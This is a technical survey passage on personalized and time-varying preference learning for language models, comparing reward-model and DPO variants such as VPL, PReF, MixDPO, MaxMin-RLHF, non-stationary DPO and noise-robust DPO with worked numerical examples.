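Variational preference learning (VPL), from 2024, uses one reward model for everyone but gives it an extra input $z$, a list of numbers that represents the user. A second network, the encoder, computes $z$ from the user's comparisons. Because a few choices are compatible with many kinds of user, the encoder produces a probability distribution $q(z \mid D_u)$ instead of a single value. In its basic form, training maximizes

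$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim q(z\mid D_u)}\Big[\sum_{D_u} \ln \sigma\big(r(x,y_w,z) - r(x,y_l,z)\big)\Big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(z\mid D_u)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

The first term rewards accurate predictions of the user's choices. The second is a penalty that grows as the user's distribution moves away from a common one, $p(z)$. This penalty keeps the encoder from giving each training user an isolated code, which would make the codes useless for new users.

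VPL can adapt to a new user after about five comparisons, with no further training, but it typically stops improving soon after that. When Shenfeld and colleagues tested VPL on simulated users, its score rose from 78% with five answers to 80% with ten, and was still 80% with twenty. In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) found that the codes barely changed as users provided more examples. They also found that VPL predicted the users it had trained on better than new ones, a sign of overfitting.

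PAL, another method from 2024, represents each user as an ideal point in a space of responses and gives higher rewards to responses closer to that point. In one version, the point is a blend of a few prototypes, so a user can fall between groups.

### A shared reward basis

Bose and colleagues use a simpler representation. A reward basis is a small set of reward functions that all users share, and each user has a weight for each function:

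$$r_u(x,y) = w_u^\top R(x,y) = \sum_{j=1}^{B} w_{u,j}\,R_j(x,y)$$

Suppose one basis function scores brevity and the other scores detail, and a user has weights of 1.5 and −0.5. A brief response scores $(1, 0)$ on the two functions and a detailed one scores $(0, 1)$. For this user, the responses have rewards of 1.5 and −0.5, a difference of 2. Under Bradley-Terry, the predicted probability that the user chooses the brief response is $\sigma(2)$, or 0.88.

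The idea comes from recommender systems, which face a similar problem because each customer has rated only a few films. These systems represent the table of all customers' ratings as the product of two much smaller tables, one describing the customers and the other the films. Because a language model can produce endless new responses, Bose and colleagues replace the table describing films with a function that can score any response. They learn how to convert the 4,096 numbers with which an existing reward model represents a response into $B$ basis scores.

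Training learns the basis and the weights together:

$$\min_{R,\{w_u\}} \sum_u \frac{1}{|D_u|}\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)\in D_u} -\ln\sigma\Big(w_u^\top\big(R(x,y_w)-R(x,y_l)\big)\Big)$$

Dividing by $|D_u|$, the number of comparisons from user $u$, gives each user the same total influence on the basis. Without this, someone who made 1,000 comparisons would have 100 times as much influence as someone who made ten.

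LoRe would not allow weights of 1.5 and −0.5, because it requires each user's weights to be non-negative and add up to 1. With the same two functions, the largest gap it allows in favour of the brief response is 1, which gives a probability of 73%. LoRe could still fit this user by learning a different basis function that rewards brevity and penalizes detail. PReF, the method of Shenfeld and colleagues, has no such restriction. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) starts from LoRe but allows negative weights, so it can represent users who dislike what others like.

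The basis functions rarely come with labels as clear as "brevity" and "detail". If $b$ and $d$ are the two scores, the user's reward is $1.5b - 0.5d$, which equals $0.5(b+d) + 1(b-d)$. A basis made of the sum and the difference, with weights of 0.5 and 1, therefore predicts the same choices, so the data can't determine which basis is right. Shenfeld and colleagues asked GPT-4 to label the main directions in their learned basis and got descriptions such as "Informal vs. Formal", which resembled the traits they had given their simulated users.

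This freedom also makes training unstable, because the basis and the weights can both change without affecting the predictions. PReF starts from a rough factorization of the table of observed choices and penalizes large user weights. Both steps made the results vary less between training runs.

The number of basis functions is a trade-off, since each adds a weight to estimate for every user. With 40 answers per user on PRISM, Shenfeld and colleagues found little benefit beyond six functions. They needed many users to judge the same pairs, which PRISM's participants hadn't done, so they used language models to generate about 50 judgments per prompt. Bose and colleagues used PRISM without added judgments, but if users never judge the same pairs, it is harder to tell whether their choices differ because of their tastes or the questions.

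A reward basis fails when no weighting of its functions can represent a user's taste. Suppose two responses are equally brief and equally detailed, but one is funny. The two-function basis gives them the same reward whatever the weights, so it predicts a 50% chance for someone who always picks the funny one. More answers from this user won't improve the prediction. This failure is most likely for users with uncommon tastes, because the few functions are trained to reduce the total loss, and a taste that few people share contributes little to it.

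*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) combines a reward basis with VPL's approach of inferring a distribution for each user. In *EpiPersona*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue that existing personalized reward models mix a person's stable traits with the circumstances of each choice. For example, someone may want short answers at work and long ones about a hobby, and a single code for that person blends the two preferences.

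EpiPersona converts each past choice into a list of numbers and replaces that list with the nearest entry in a codebook that all users share. One person's choice at work and another's while shopping could both map to an entry for people who value efficiency. The reward model then takes the user's entries and the current situation as input. Zhang and colleagues report especially large gains when the test situations differ from those in the user's history. The method assumes that the underlying traits are stable, so it doesn't address what to do when a user's traits have changed.

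### Learning a new user from a few answers

Once the basis is fixed, adding a user means estimating only a few weights. This is ordinary logistic regression, which has a single best solution and avoids the instability of learning the basis. The developer can also refit the weights later without retraining the basis.

PReF reduces the number of answers it needs by choosing its questions. It describes a question by $\phi$, the difference between the two responses' basis scores. The uncertainty about the user's answer is proportional to

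$$\sqrt{\phi^\top H^{-1}\phi}, \qquad H = \lambda I + \sum_s p_s(1-p_s)\,\phi_s\phi_s^\top.$$

The sum covers the questions already asked, $p_s$ is the predicted probability that the user would choose the first response, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty on large weights. An answer is most informative when the model can't predict it, because $p_s(1-p_s)$ is 0.25 when the two responses are equally likely to be chosen but only about 0.10 when the model is 88% sure.

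Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 and the user has answered four toss-up questions in which the responses differed by one unit of brevity. $H$'s entry for brevity is now $1 + 4 \times 0.25 = 2$, and its entry for detail is still 1. Another question about brevity has an uncertainty of $\sqrt{1/2}$, or 0.71, compared with 1 for a question about detail. PReF would therefore select a question about detail next. With this strategy, 15 questions worked as well as more than 40 chosen at random.

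Shenfeld and colleagues then tried the method on 28 volunteers, each of whom compared 30 pairs of responses. The first 15 choices set the user's weights. In the other 15, the volunteers preferred a personalized response to GPT-4o's original 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57% to 77%. This result is encouraging because the basis came entirely from simulated users. But the comparison with unmodified responses doesn't show how much of the gain came from personalization, since some of the changes might have pleased almost anyone.

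Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *FSPO*, dispense with user weights and put the person's past choices in the prompt. Each training example contains several choices by one user, plus another choice by the same user for the model to predict:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{u}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}_\theta(x,y_w,y_l \mid \text{$N$ other choices by } u)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_\theta$ is a preference loss such as DPO's. Training over many users teaches the model to infer a person's tastes from examples, a process called meta-learning. In one version, the model first writes a description of the user and then uses it to answer. People can read this description, and a developer could let the user correct it.

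Singh and colleagues trained on more than a million synthetic preferences. They had a model generate varied points of view on each question, and when a simulated person's description was too vague to determine their choice, the model added details until it was specific enough. The personalized responses beat those of an unpersonalized model 87% of the time with simulated users and 70% with real ones. Simulated users probably reveal their tastes more clearly, since the researchers designed them to be consistent.

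Singh and colleagues point out that $N$ two-way choices can distinguish at most $2^N$ kinds of user. The new PRISM users in Bose and colleagues' experiments had about four comparisons each, enough to distinguish at most 16 kinds, and fewer once we allow for careless answers. Few-example methods therefore depend heavily on what they learned from earlier users, and should work worst for people unlike any of those users.

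### MixDPO and the strength of preferences

People also differ in how strongly they hold the same preference. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, account for this while training a single language model for everyone. In DPO, the constant $\beta$ determines how a gap in the model's probabilities translates into a predicted choice. A high $\beta$ means that people reliably choose the better response, and a low one means that their choices are close to random. MixDPO treats $\beta$ as varying between comparisons and learns its distribution $p(\beta)$ along with the language model:

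$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MixDPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\ln \mathbb{E}_{\beta\sim p(\beta)}\,\sigma(\beta\Delta)\Big], \qquad \Delta = \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

The researchers try log-normal and gamma distributions for $\beta$, but a simpler distribution is enough to show the effect. Suppose the model favours response A over response B by a gap of 50. With $\beta$ fixed at 0.1, the predicted share of choices for B is only 0.7%. If $\beta$ is 0.02 for half the choices and 0.18 for the other half, the average is still 0.1, but the predicted share for B rises to 13%. Each choice of B then changes the gap only about a seventh as fast during training.

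This protects the model from careless answers, but it can also reduce the influence of a minority user who really does want B. Because $\beta$ is always positive, MixDPO assumes that everyone leans towards the same response, some more strongly than others, so it cannot represent 70 people who prefer A and 30 who prefer B. Imai and colleagues acknowledge that their method models differences in how strongly people respond to a shared idea of quality, but not disagreement about what quality is.

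The researchers measured results for subgroups by the preference margin, which is how much more probable the model makes the chosen response than the rejected one, on a log scale. Under DPO, education groups that contributed fewer comparisons tended to have smaller margins. On PRISM, with the model Pythia-2.8B, both versions of MixDPO increased margins over DPO across age, gender, education and employment, and for every type of conversation. The average margin rose whether the researchers weighted comparisons equally or subgroups equally.

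These gains are weaker evidence of fairness than they appear. A model could double all its margins without changing which response it ranks higher in any pair. The average margin can also rise because the model becomes more confident about choices it already predicted correctly. Accuracy for each subgroup would show whether MixDPO predicts more of that subgroup's choices correctly.

The overall results were mixed. Imai and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo compare each model's responses with those of the SFT model it started from. The table shows how often the trained model won.

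| Dataset and model | DPO | MixDPO, log-normal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia-2.8B | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| PRISM, Llama-3.2-1B | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| Community Alignment, Pythia-2.8B | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
| Community Alignment, Llama-3.2-1B | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| Anthropic HH, Pythia-2.8B | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| Anthropic HH, Llama-3.2-1B | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

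The gamma version did best on PRISM, but on Anthropic HH, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, it lost to DPO by 11 and 17 points. The researchers expected MixDPO to behave like DPO on such data, where preferences vary less, so these losses need an explanation. The log-normal version is the safer choice because it did at least as well as DPO in all six comparisons, though the improvement was statistically significant in only one. It added 2% to training time.

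### When one answer must serve everyone

Sometimes a developer can't give different users different answers. Suppose a hospital uses a language model to write a leaflet and can print only one of three versions, A (short), B (medium length) or C (long). Assume that 70% of patients prefer shorter leaflets, while the other 30% like B best and A least, and that patients always choose the leaflet they rate higher.

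| Leaflet | Rating from the 70% | Rating from the 30% | Average share of choices won | Lower of the two ratings | Share who like it best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (brief) | 3 | 0 | 70% | 0 | 70% |
| B (medium) | 2 | 2 | 65% | 2 | 30% |
| C (long) | 0 | 1 | 15% | 0 | 0% |

Pooled training picks A. The voting rule it follows, as Siththaranjan and colleagues proved, is the Borda count, which ranks responses by the average share of choices they win against the alternatives. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. If the data covers all pairs equally and the model can give each response any reward, training stops changing the reward for response $y$ when

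$$\sum_z \sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) = \sum_z P(y\succ z),$$

where $P(y \succ z)$ is the share of people who choose $y$ over $z$. The left side is the total that the model predicts for $y$, and the right side is the total in the data. Since the left side rises with $r(y)$, a response that wins more often must have a higher reward.

One objection is that adding near-copies of an answer can change the result. Suppose the language model generates two almost identical long leaflets. Everyone prefers B to both, so B's average rises to 77%, while A's stays at 70%. Pooled training now picks B, although no patient has changed their mind. Halpern and colleagues note in the same survey that language models tend to produce many versions of the same answer. Taking a majority vote on each pair before training avoids the problem here, because A still wins every vote, but it discards the size of each majority.

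Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda count also rewards dishonesty. After the extra copy appears, the 70% could pretend to like B least, which would lower B's average to 30% and make A win again.

MaxMin-RLHF picks B. Chakraborty and colleagues train the language model $\pi$ to maximize the result for whichever group is worst off:

$$\max_\pi \min_k \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[r_k(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big)$$

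The last term is the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. If we ignore it, A and C each get a rating of 0 from some group, whereas nobody rates B below 2.

Chakraborty and colleagues used film reviews to show why this can be valuable. Most of their users wanted positive reviews and barely cared about length, while the rest wanted short reviews and barely cared about tone. Ordinary RLHF produced reviews that were positive but not short, even though short, positive reviews would have suited both groups.

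The strongest objection to MaxMin is that it ignores group size. B would still win if only 1% of patients disliked A. MaxMin also compares ratings between groups, but preference comparisons alone don't show how one group's ratings compare with another's. Adding 3 to all the ratings from the 30% changes none of their choices, but it raises A's lowest rating to 3 while B's stays at 2, so MaxMin switches to A. The developer therefore has to decide what counts as equally bad for different people. *MPO* (2025) criticizes the method as unstable to train and computationally demanding, because it needs several reward models and has to balance competing goals.

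Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a cautious alternative that doesn't require groups, called distributional preference learning. It predicts a range of ratings for each response instead of a single score, and the developer can choose the response with the best low-end rating. In the leaflet example, this also selects B. They tested the method on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful response higher for 25% of these prompts. Using the bottom 1% of the predicted range reduced this to 13%, and accuracy in judging helpfulness fell by only two points. However, it's impossible to tell disagreement from careless answers using anonymous choices alone, so the method may reject a good response because people judged it inconsistently.

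Reward ensembles preserve both opinions. Halpern and colleagues train several reward models, each with a weight $\alpha_j$, and aim for what they call pairwise calibration:

$$\sum_j \alpha_j\,\mathbf{1}\big[r_j(x,y_1) > r_j(x,y_2)\big] = P(y_1 \succ y_2)$$

The left side is the weighted share of reward models that score $y_1$ higher. For the leaflets, two models with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 match the patients exactly. If the hospital used the ensemble to choose a leaflet at random, it would print A with 70% probability and B with 30%.

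The researchers prove that an ensemble can reach an average squared error of $\varepsilon$ with a number of models at most proportional to $1/\varepsilon$. In practice, they add one model at a time, training each on the errors that remain. On four datasets, two to four models matched the split of opinion better than any single model that always sides with one response. This is a fairly weak test, since an ordinary Bradley-Terry model can also predict a 70/30 split. The ensemble's advantage is that it contains several distinct rankings, each of which can guide a different answer.

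An ensemble needs several annotators for every comparison, though it doesn't need to know who they are. Its main drawback here is that a random choice pleases fewer people on average. A patient has a 58% chance of getting their favourite leaflet, compared with 70% if the hospital always prints A. Matching how people split on every pair of leaflets also doesn't guarantee matching how many people have each leaflet as their favourite. If half of a population ranks the leaflets A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, every pair splits evenly. Every pair also splits evenly if half rank them A, C, B and half B, C, A. But B is nobody's favourite in the first population, while half of the second population likes it best.

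Freedman makes the voting rule explicit. Each person's reward model serves as a juror that ranks the candidate responses, and the jury elects one. Her main rule is instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the least popular candidate and transfers its votes until one wins. This rule would choose A, with or without the extra copy of C, and 30% of patients would get the leaflet they like least. In her experiments with simulated jurors, the voting rule and the make-up of the jury could both substantially change the outcome. A developer using this approach can publish both, so that people who lose the vote can see why and argue for a different rule.

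## Giving recent preferences more weight in training

None of the training methods described so far uses the date of a comparison. When users' preferences have really changed and the model should follow them, a developer can give recent comparisons more weight during fine-tuning. Son and colleagues built this into DPO and called the result non-stationary DPO.

### Discounting old comparisons

The method starts from a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which the reward depends on the time step $t$, which could be a day or a month:

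$$P(A \succ B \mid x,t) = \sigma\big(r(x,A,t) - r(x,B,t)\big)$$

Statisticians have used models like this to follow sports teams whose strength changes. Fitting a separate reward for each step would leave little data for any of them. Son and colleagues therefore estimate only the reward at the present step, $T$, and treat older comparisons as weaker evidence about it. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\,\ln\sigma(h_i), \qquad h_i = s(y_{w,i}) - s(y_{l,i}).$$

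Here $s$ is the reward implied by the language model's probabilities, as in ordinary DPO, and $h_i$ is the gap in $s$ between the winning and losing responses in comparison $i$, made at step $t_i$. The discount factor $\gamma$ gives comparisons from the latest step a weight of 1, those from the step before a weight of $\gamma$, then $\gamma^2$, and so on. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the loss becomes that of ordinary DPO.

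The gradient for one comparison shows what the discount changes:

$$-\beta\,\gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\,\sigma(-h_i)\,\big(\nabla \ln\pi_\theta(y_{w,i}\mid x_i) - \nabla\ln\pi_\theta(y_{l,i}\mid x_i)\big)$$

The final bracket determines the direction of the update, which makes the winner more likely and the loser less likely. The factor $\sigma(-h_i)$ is the probability the model gives to the choice the person didn't make, so comparisons the model gets wrong have more influence. The discount multiplies this factor and doesn't affect the bracket.

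An old comparison can therefore still outweigh a new one. Suppose the model gives B a probability of 88%, a comparison from the latest step ranks B above A, and one from 20 steps earlier ranks A above B. With $\gamma$ at 0.95, the new comparison has a weight of $1 \times 0.12 = 0.12$, and the old one has a weight of $0.36 \times 0.88 = 0.32$. Training moves the model back towards A until the two weights are equal.

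### How quickly the new preference wins

Suppose a dataset has the same number of comparisons between A and B at each of 100 steps. Everyone chose A until 20 steps ago and has chosen B since. The new preference accounts for 20% of the data, but with a factor of 0.95 its share of the weight is

$$\frac{1-0.95^{20}}{1-0.95^{100}} \approx 65\%.$$

A fully trained model then predicts that people choose B 65% of the time. This is still too low, since everyone now chooses B, but it greatly affects what the model writes. With $\beta$ at 0.1, training multiplies the starting model's odds of writing B rather than A by about 400, whereas ordinary DPO would multiply the odds of writing A rather than B by about a million.

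The model favours whichever response has more than half the weight. With a discount factor of 0.95, the new preference passes half about 14 steps after the reversal, compared with 51 steps under pooled training. If each choice counts as one step, a discounted model would start favouring B at the fourteenth B for the user in the earlier example, who chose A seventy times before switching.

The main alternative is a sliding window, which gives full weight to every comparison from the last $w$ steps and discards the rest. The table compares the two approaches on the same 100 steps.

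| Weighting | Weight of the new preference 20 steps after a reversal | Steps until it passes half | Effective steps of data if nothing has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 51 | 100 |
| Factor of 0.99 | 29% | 38 | 92 |
| Factor of 0.95 | 65% | 14 | 39 |
| Factor of 0.90 | 88% | 7 | 19 |
| Window of 39 steps | 51% | 20 | 39 |
| Window of 20 steps | 100% | 11 | 20 |

The last column shows the drawback of giving old comparisons less weight. If preferences haven't changed, the old comparisons are as good as the new ones, and shrinking their weight wastes them. The effective number of steps is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights. This is the number of equally weighted steps that would give an estimate with the same random error. With a factor of 0.95, 100 steps are equivalent to only 39, which makes the random error about 1.6 times as large.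 Keeping records for longer doesn't help, because even an endless history would be equivalent to $(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma) = 39$ steps.

A discount factor of 0.95 and a window of 39 steps therefore give equally noisy estimates when preferences are stable. After a reversal, the discount responds sooner, but the window drops all the old preferences after 39 steps, when they still hold 13% of the discounted weight.

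How quickly a comparison loses weight depends on the length of the time step as well as the decay factor. With a factor of 0.95 per week, a comparison keeps 7% of its weight after a year, but with the same factor applied daily, it keeps practically none.

### What the theory guarantees

Son and colleagues also prove a bound on regret, which is how much less reward the trained model earns at the present step than the best model would. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is

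$$\text{regret} \lesssim d\,B_T^{1/2}\,n^{-1/4}, \qquad \text{with}\quad \gamma = 1-\sqrt{\frac{B_T}{dT}}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of comparisons and $d$ is the number of features that determine the reward. $B_T$ is an upper limit on the total change in preferences, counting every change along the way. The discount factor should be lower when preferences change more.

The proof assumes that the developer knows $B_T$, but doesn't require knowing when or how the changes happened. It also assumes that every past step contributes at least one comparison and no more than a fixed number. The remaining assumptions are standard for this kind of proof: the model is linear in fixed features, and the starting model's responses vary enough to reveal the effect of each feature.

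For preferences that never change, comparable methods achieve a rate of $n^{-1/2}$, so halving the regret bound takes four times as much data, compared with 16 times as much at $n^{-1/4}$. The bound is also useful only if change is limited. If preferences keep changing at a steady pace, $B_T$ grows in proportion to $n$, and the bound gets worse as data accumulates.

The bound cannot hold for every change that the assumptions allow. If everyone's preferences reverse between the last training step and the present, no comparison in the data reflects the reversal, so no amount of that data can remove the regret. Yet for a fixed $B_T$, the bound shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. The guarantee is more believable for changes that happened long enough ago for plenty of data to have been collected since.

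Nobody knows $B_T$ for real users, so the formula for $\gamma$ is a rough guide. It gives a sensible value in the paper's synthetic experiment, which has eight features and 20 comparisons at each of 100 steps. Preferences stay fixed for 33 steps, rotate gradually over the next 33, then stay fixed again. The total movement is about 3.1, so the formula gives a $\gamma$ of about 0.94.

In that experiment, any factor from 0.5 to 0.97 gave an accuracy above 80%, though low factors needed more training. A factor of 0.5 leaves three effective steps, or 60 comparisons. That is enough for a problem with eight unknowns and a stable final period, but a language model has far more to learn. Sliding windows were as accurate as discounting when they covered only the final, stable period, and less accurate when they extended back into the change. Son and colleagues tested windows only in this synthetic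 setting.

### Tests on a language model

For the main experiments, Son and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, a model from 2023, with low-rank adapters. They created three kinds of change.

The first was a sudden switch between two reward models that stood in for people. The researchers took 10,000 pairs of responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, and assigned each pair at random to one of 100 steps. A reward model called PairRM picked the better response in each pair until step 51, 66 or 81, and another called ArmoRM picked it from then on. With the switch at step 81 and a factor of 0.95, the pairs judged by ArmoRM get 65% of the weight and the older pairs get 35%, as in the worked example. The researchers also varied the share of pairs on which the two models disagreed, from 50% to 100%.

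In the second change, the simulated population shifted gradually from American opinions to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil over the middle third of the steps. The opinions came from GlobalOpinionQA, which contains survey questions on world issues and the share of people in each country who gave each answer. The researchers kept only answers whose popularity differed by at least 20 percentage points between the United States and the other country.

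The third was a change from valuing helpfulness to valuing safety, using prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data. These values conflict when someone asks, for example, how best to rob a store. ArmoRM scores helpfulness and safety separately, so the researchers used its helpfulness score for the old preferences and its safety score for the new ones. They tested both a sudden and a gradual change.

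| Change | Result compared with ordinary DPO |
|---|---|
| Reward model to reward model | Up to about 20 points more accurate when the switch was late and most pairs changed, and about equal when 70% or fewer changed |
| American opinions to another country's | Above 60% accuracy, compared with about 55% |
| Helpfulness to safety, sudden | Up to about 20 points more accurate, with larger gaps for later changes |
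| Helpfulness to safety, gradual | More than 10 points more accurate |
| No change | About equal |

The last row is encouraging because a developer often doesn't know whether preferences have changed. But the dataset had 10,000 comparisons, so the model could lose more than half of its effective data without much harm. A reward model trained on a few dozen choices from one person could tolerate much less loss.

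The researchers also tried adding the time step to the prompt and training with ordinary DPO. A model could in principle learn from this what people preferred at each step, but on the opinion data it did no better than ordinary DPO without the time step. One possible reason is that the test used step 101, which was not in the training data. A step number also has no meaning of its own, unlike a preference description such as "avoids risk", which uses words the model has already learned. Real dates might work better, since language models have learned something about when events happened.

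The size of these gains depends on how the researchers set up the tests. All the changes were simulated, and nearly all of them affected everyone at once. In the sudden helpfulness-to-safety test, the researchers also set the discount factor from the known change point $t_{cp}$:

$$\gamma = 1 - \frac{\ln 100}{100 - t_{cp}}$$

For a change at step 81, this gives 0.76, which leaves the old preferences with less than 1% of the weight. A factor of 0.95 would leave them with about 35%. A developer who knew exactly when preferences changed could delete the older data, so the tests with a fixed factor of 0.95 are better evidence for how the method would work in practice. The printed formula for the gradual test wrongly runs from safety back to helpfulness during the transition, probably because of a misprint.

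Accuracy in these experiments is how often the model ranks a pair of responses in the right order. It doesn't measure how strong the model's new preference is or what the model writes.

### When only some users have changed

Discounting older preferences assumes that current preferences are the right target, which is easier to defend for a whole population than for each person in it. Son and colleagues acknowledge this assumption by comparing their method to two objectives that Carroll and colleagues analysed. The method treats current preferences as correct, as privileged reward does, and then serves future users a model fixed to their past preferences, as initial reward does.

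Suppose two users have each made 100 choices, one per step. The first has never changed their mind, and the second switched from A to B 20 steps ago. The best decay factor for the first user is 1, which gives all 100 choices full weight. The second needs a factor low enough to suppress the first 80. Using 0.95 for both reduces the first user's effective data by 61%, yet 35% of the second user's weight remains on a preference they have abandoned. In a shared model, a factor below 1 also reduces the influence of people who rarely give feedback, since more of their comparisons are old.

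Most interests may last rather than fade. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) analysed 1,554 sustained interests in the activity of real users. Users kept returning to 77% of them, while 13% faded. Discounting older evidence suits the interests that faded. When an interest lasts, old and new evidence agree, so discounting won't mislead the model, but it throws away good evidence. These figures describe what people engaged with, not which responses they prefer.

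A person's preferences can also change in some respects and not others. Someone who used to want concise answers and now wants detailed ones probably still wants them to be accurate. Discounting older examples by date weakens the evidence for accuracy as much as the evidence for conciseness. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) calls this partial stationarity and proposes a method that forgets selectively.

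Their system doesn't fine-tune a language model. A small reward model predicts how a user would rate several responses from existing language models, and the system shows the user one of them. Because it sees only the rating for that response, it must sometimes try responses that it is unsure about. For each user $u$, it keeps a running average of its prediction errors:

$$e_u \leftarrow 0.3\,e_u + 0.7\,|r - \hat r|$$

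Here $r$ is the user's rating, from 0 to 1, and $\hat r$ is the predicted rating. When $e_u$ is high, the system experiments more with that user. If an error is larger than the user's average, the system also lowers its confidence about similar cases and leaves the rest unchanged.

Suppose the system usually predicts a user's ratings to within 0.05. If the user's tastes change and the next prediction is off by 0.50, the average error jumps from 0.05 to about 0.37, so the system reacts immediately. A single careless rating would cause the same reaction, but if the following prediction is accurate again, the average drops to 0.14, so the system experiments only briefly.

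Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy tested PEARL, which uses selective forgetting, on ratings from PRISM after inverting all the ratings of some users. With half the users inverted, the responses PEARL selected had an average rating of 0.641. A version that kept learning but never experimented scored 0.601, the best sliding window scored 0.560, and random selection scored 0.542. With no users inverted, PEARL scored 0.681 and the version without experimentation scored 0.684, so selective forgetting barely lowered the average rating.

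The poor result for sliding windows is partly due to their size. The largest window held 1,000 interactions for about 1,500 users, or less than one per user. A fairer test would give each user a separate window. The simulated change also reversed all of a user's preferences, so the experiment tests whether the method can identify which users have changed, but not which of a user's preferences have changed.

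PEARL's advantage also took time to appear. The main results come after ten passes through the same interactions, but real users won't rate the same responses ten times. After one pass with half the users inverted, PEARL led the version without experimentation by 0.4 points out of 100, which could be due to chance. With a quarter inverted, it trailed by 1.3 points.

Other recent methods learn what to keep, or separate lasting tastes from passing ones. *WASP* (Xie, Liao and colleagues, 2026) trains a network that turns a user's history into a low-rank adapter. A learned gate determines how much of the user's previous state to carry into each update, so the developer doesn't have to choose a discount factor. The timing of updates depends on how well the current adapter predicts each user's new interactions. Poor predictions raise a running total, accurate ones lower it, though never below zero,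 and the system updates the adapter when the total passes a threshold. A lasting change in preferences keeps raising the total, but accurate predictions offset an occasional surprise, so WASP is less sensitive than PEARL to a single odd answer.

*User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) gives each user two lists of numbers, one for long-term preferences and one for short-term ones. Only the short-term list decays, by 10% per turn, so a passing request fades while lasting tastes remain. The rate is the same for everyone, however. *An Efficient LLM-based Evolutional Recommendation with Locate-Forget-Update Paradigm* (2025) discards only the older interactions that no longer help predict what the user wants. This method recommends products rather than writing responses, but the same filter could work on preference comparisons. *Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) weights the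 DPO loss by turn within a single conversation instead of by date.

A developer could also keep non-stationary DPO and choose a separate factor for each user by testing which one best predicts that person's latest choices. For users with too few recent choices to tell the factors apart, a shared factor close to 1 is the safer default because it loses little data.

### When the answers are merely inconsistent

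If a person's answers vary but their preferences don't change, discounting older answers makes the noise worse because it leaves fewer answers to average over. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) instead applies the corrected loss described earlier to DPO, assuming that people record the wrong choice with a known probability $\varepsilon$.

In ordinary DPO, a comparison influences the model in proportion to $\sigma(-h)$, the probability the model gives to the choice the person didn't make. The corrected loss changes this to

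$$\sigma(-h) + \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, the added term is 0.33, so every comparison, including the mistaken ones, moves the model further towards its recorded winner. Correct records outnumber mistakes four to one, so most of this extra movement is in the right direction. An earlier method, conservative DPO, uses $\sigma(-h) - \varepsilon$ instead. A comparison then stops moving the model towards its winner once the model gives that winner a probability of 80%, so the model reproduces the noise in the data.

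The correction can't recover the information lost to mistakes, so reaching a given level of performance takes about $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many comparisons as with clean data. That is 2.8 times as many at an error rate of 20% and 25 times at 40%. If the data covers the relevant features well, the model's error still shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$. With weaker coverage, the guaranteed rate slows to $n^{-1/4}$, the same as for non-stationary DPO. Random mistakes are in this sense easier to handle than changing preferences, because more data averages them out and old data stays valid.

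Chowdhury and colleagues tested the method by training GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews after randomly reversing 40% of the comparisons. The table shows the average score for positive sentiment after 1,000 training steps, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| DPO on clean data | 0.99 |
| DPO on noisy data | 0.88 |
| Conservative DPO on noisy data | 0.83 |
| Corrected DPO on noisy data | 0.99 |

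This is an easy task for the method because the mistakes were random and the researchers knew how many there were. They also trained Llama-2-7B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with $\varepsilon$ set to 0.1. Corrected DPO improved the model's win rate over the SFT version by 51%, compared with 46% for ordinary DPO and 39% for conservative DPO.

With real data, developers usually tune $\varepsilon$ by trial and error. They can estimate it more directly by repeating questions. For example, the 68% retest rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* corresponds to an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.2 if everyone errs at the same rate.

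Later work relaxes the assumption that mistakes are random and equally likely everywhere. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, distinguish poor-quality responses from wrongly ordered pairs and aim to protect DPO against both. *RE-PO* argues against treating all labels as equally reliable, since annotators differ in expertise and effort. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, consider an attacker who reverses chosen labels to steer the model. Their defence removes or downweights the comparisons with the greatest potential impact, which introduces some bias when those comparisons are genuine.

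A developer whose data contains both change and noise can multiply the noise-corrected loss by the discount. Suppose everyone switched from A to B 20 steps ago, and 20% of all records are wrong. With a discount factor of 0.95, B wins 59% of the weighted comparisons. The noise correction raises this to 65%, the same share as in the example without errors. The other 35% comes from records made before the switch, which still carry some weight.

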